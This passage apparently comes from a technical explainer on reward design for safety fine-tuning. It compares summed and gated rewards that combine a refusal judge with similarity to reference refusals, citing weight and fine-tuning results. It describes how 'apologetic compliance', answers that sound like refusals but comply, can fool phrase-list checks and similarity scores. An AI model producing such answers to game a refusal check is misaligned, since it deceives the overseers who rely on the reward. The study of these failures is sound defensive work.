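The judge scores all four answers on the correct side of 0.5. But the sum slightly reinforces the apologetic compliance and discourages the reworded refusal, because the difference in similarity (0.60) outweighs the difference in judge scores (0.30). The gate gives both refusals positive advantages and both compliant answers negative ones.

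Giving the judge's score a weight above 2, the ratio of the two differences, would also correct this example. A less certain judge would require a higher weight. The weights matter in real training too. When Mu and colleagues set the weights of their rules by hand, the trained model refused harmful requests in the intended style only 2.9% of the time. Multiplying the weights by ten raised this to 67.5%, and fitting them to examples gave 76.7%.

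Rounding d to 0 or 1 before adding would also fix the order. But if no answer in a group declines, the rounded sum would score the apologetic compliance highest, as similarity alone would. The gate gives every answer in that group 0, so the model learns nothing from it.

That is safer, but training may stall if the model almost never refuses. Fine-tuning on example refusals first should help. Sun and colleagues did this with 100 prompts, and after 20 steps of reinforcement learning their smallest model had a reward of 0.75, compared with 0.42 without the fine-tuning. Their reward has no similarity gate, so the benefit could be larger or smaller with one.

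Several of the five methods already use gates, but none makes the reward for similarity to a reference depend on a check for refusal. AlphaAlign gives its helpfulness reward only to answers that don't refuse, and Kim and colleagues multiply the whole reward by 0 if the format is wrong.

A gate also makes the check's mistakes affect the reward more. With AlphaAlign's phrase list as the check, the apologetic compliance would get a reward of 1.80 and the reworded refusal would get 0. A judge that reads the request and the whole answer, or an NLI model used to classify whether the assistant declined, is a better candidate. Either one needs testing on apologetic compliance and reworded refusals before training, because the similarity score can't correct the check's errors.
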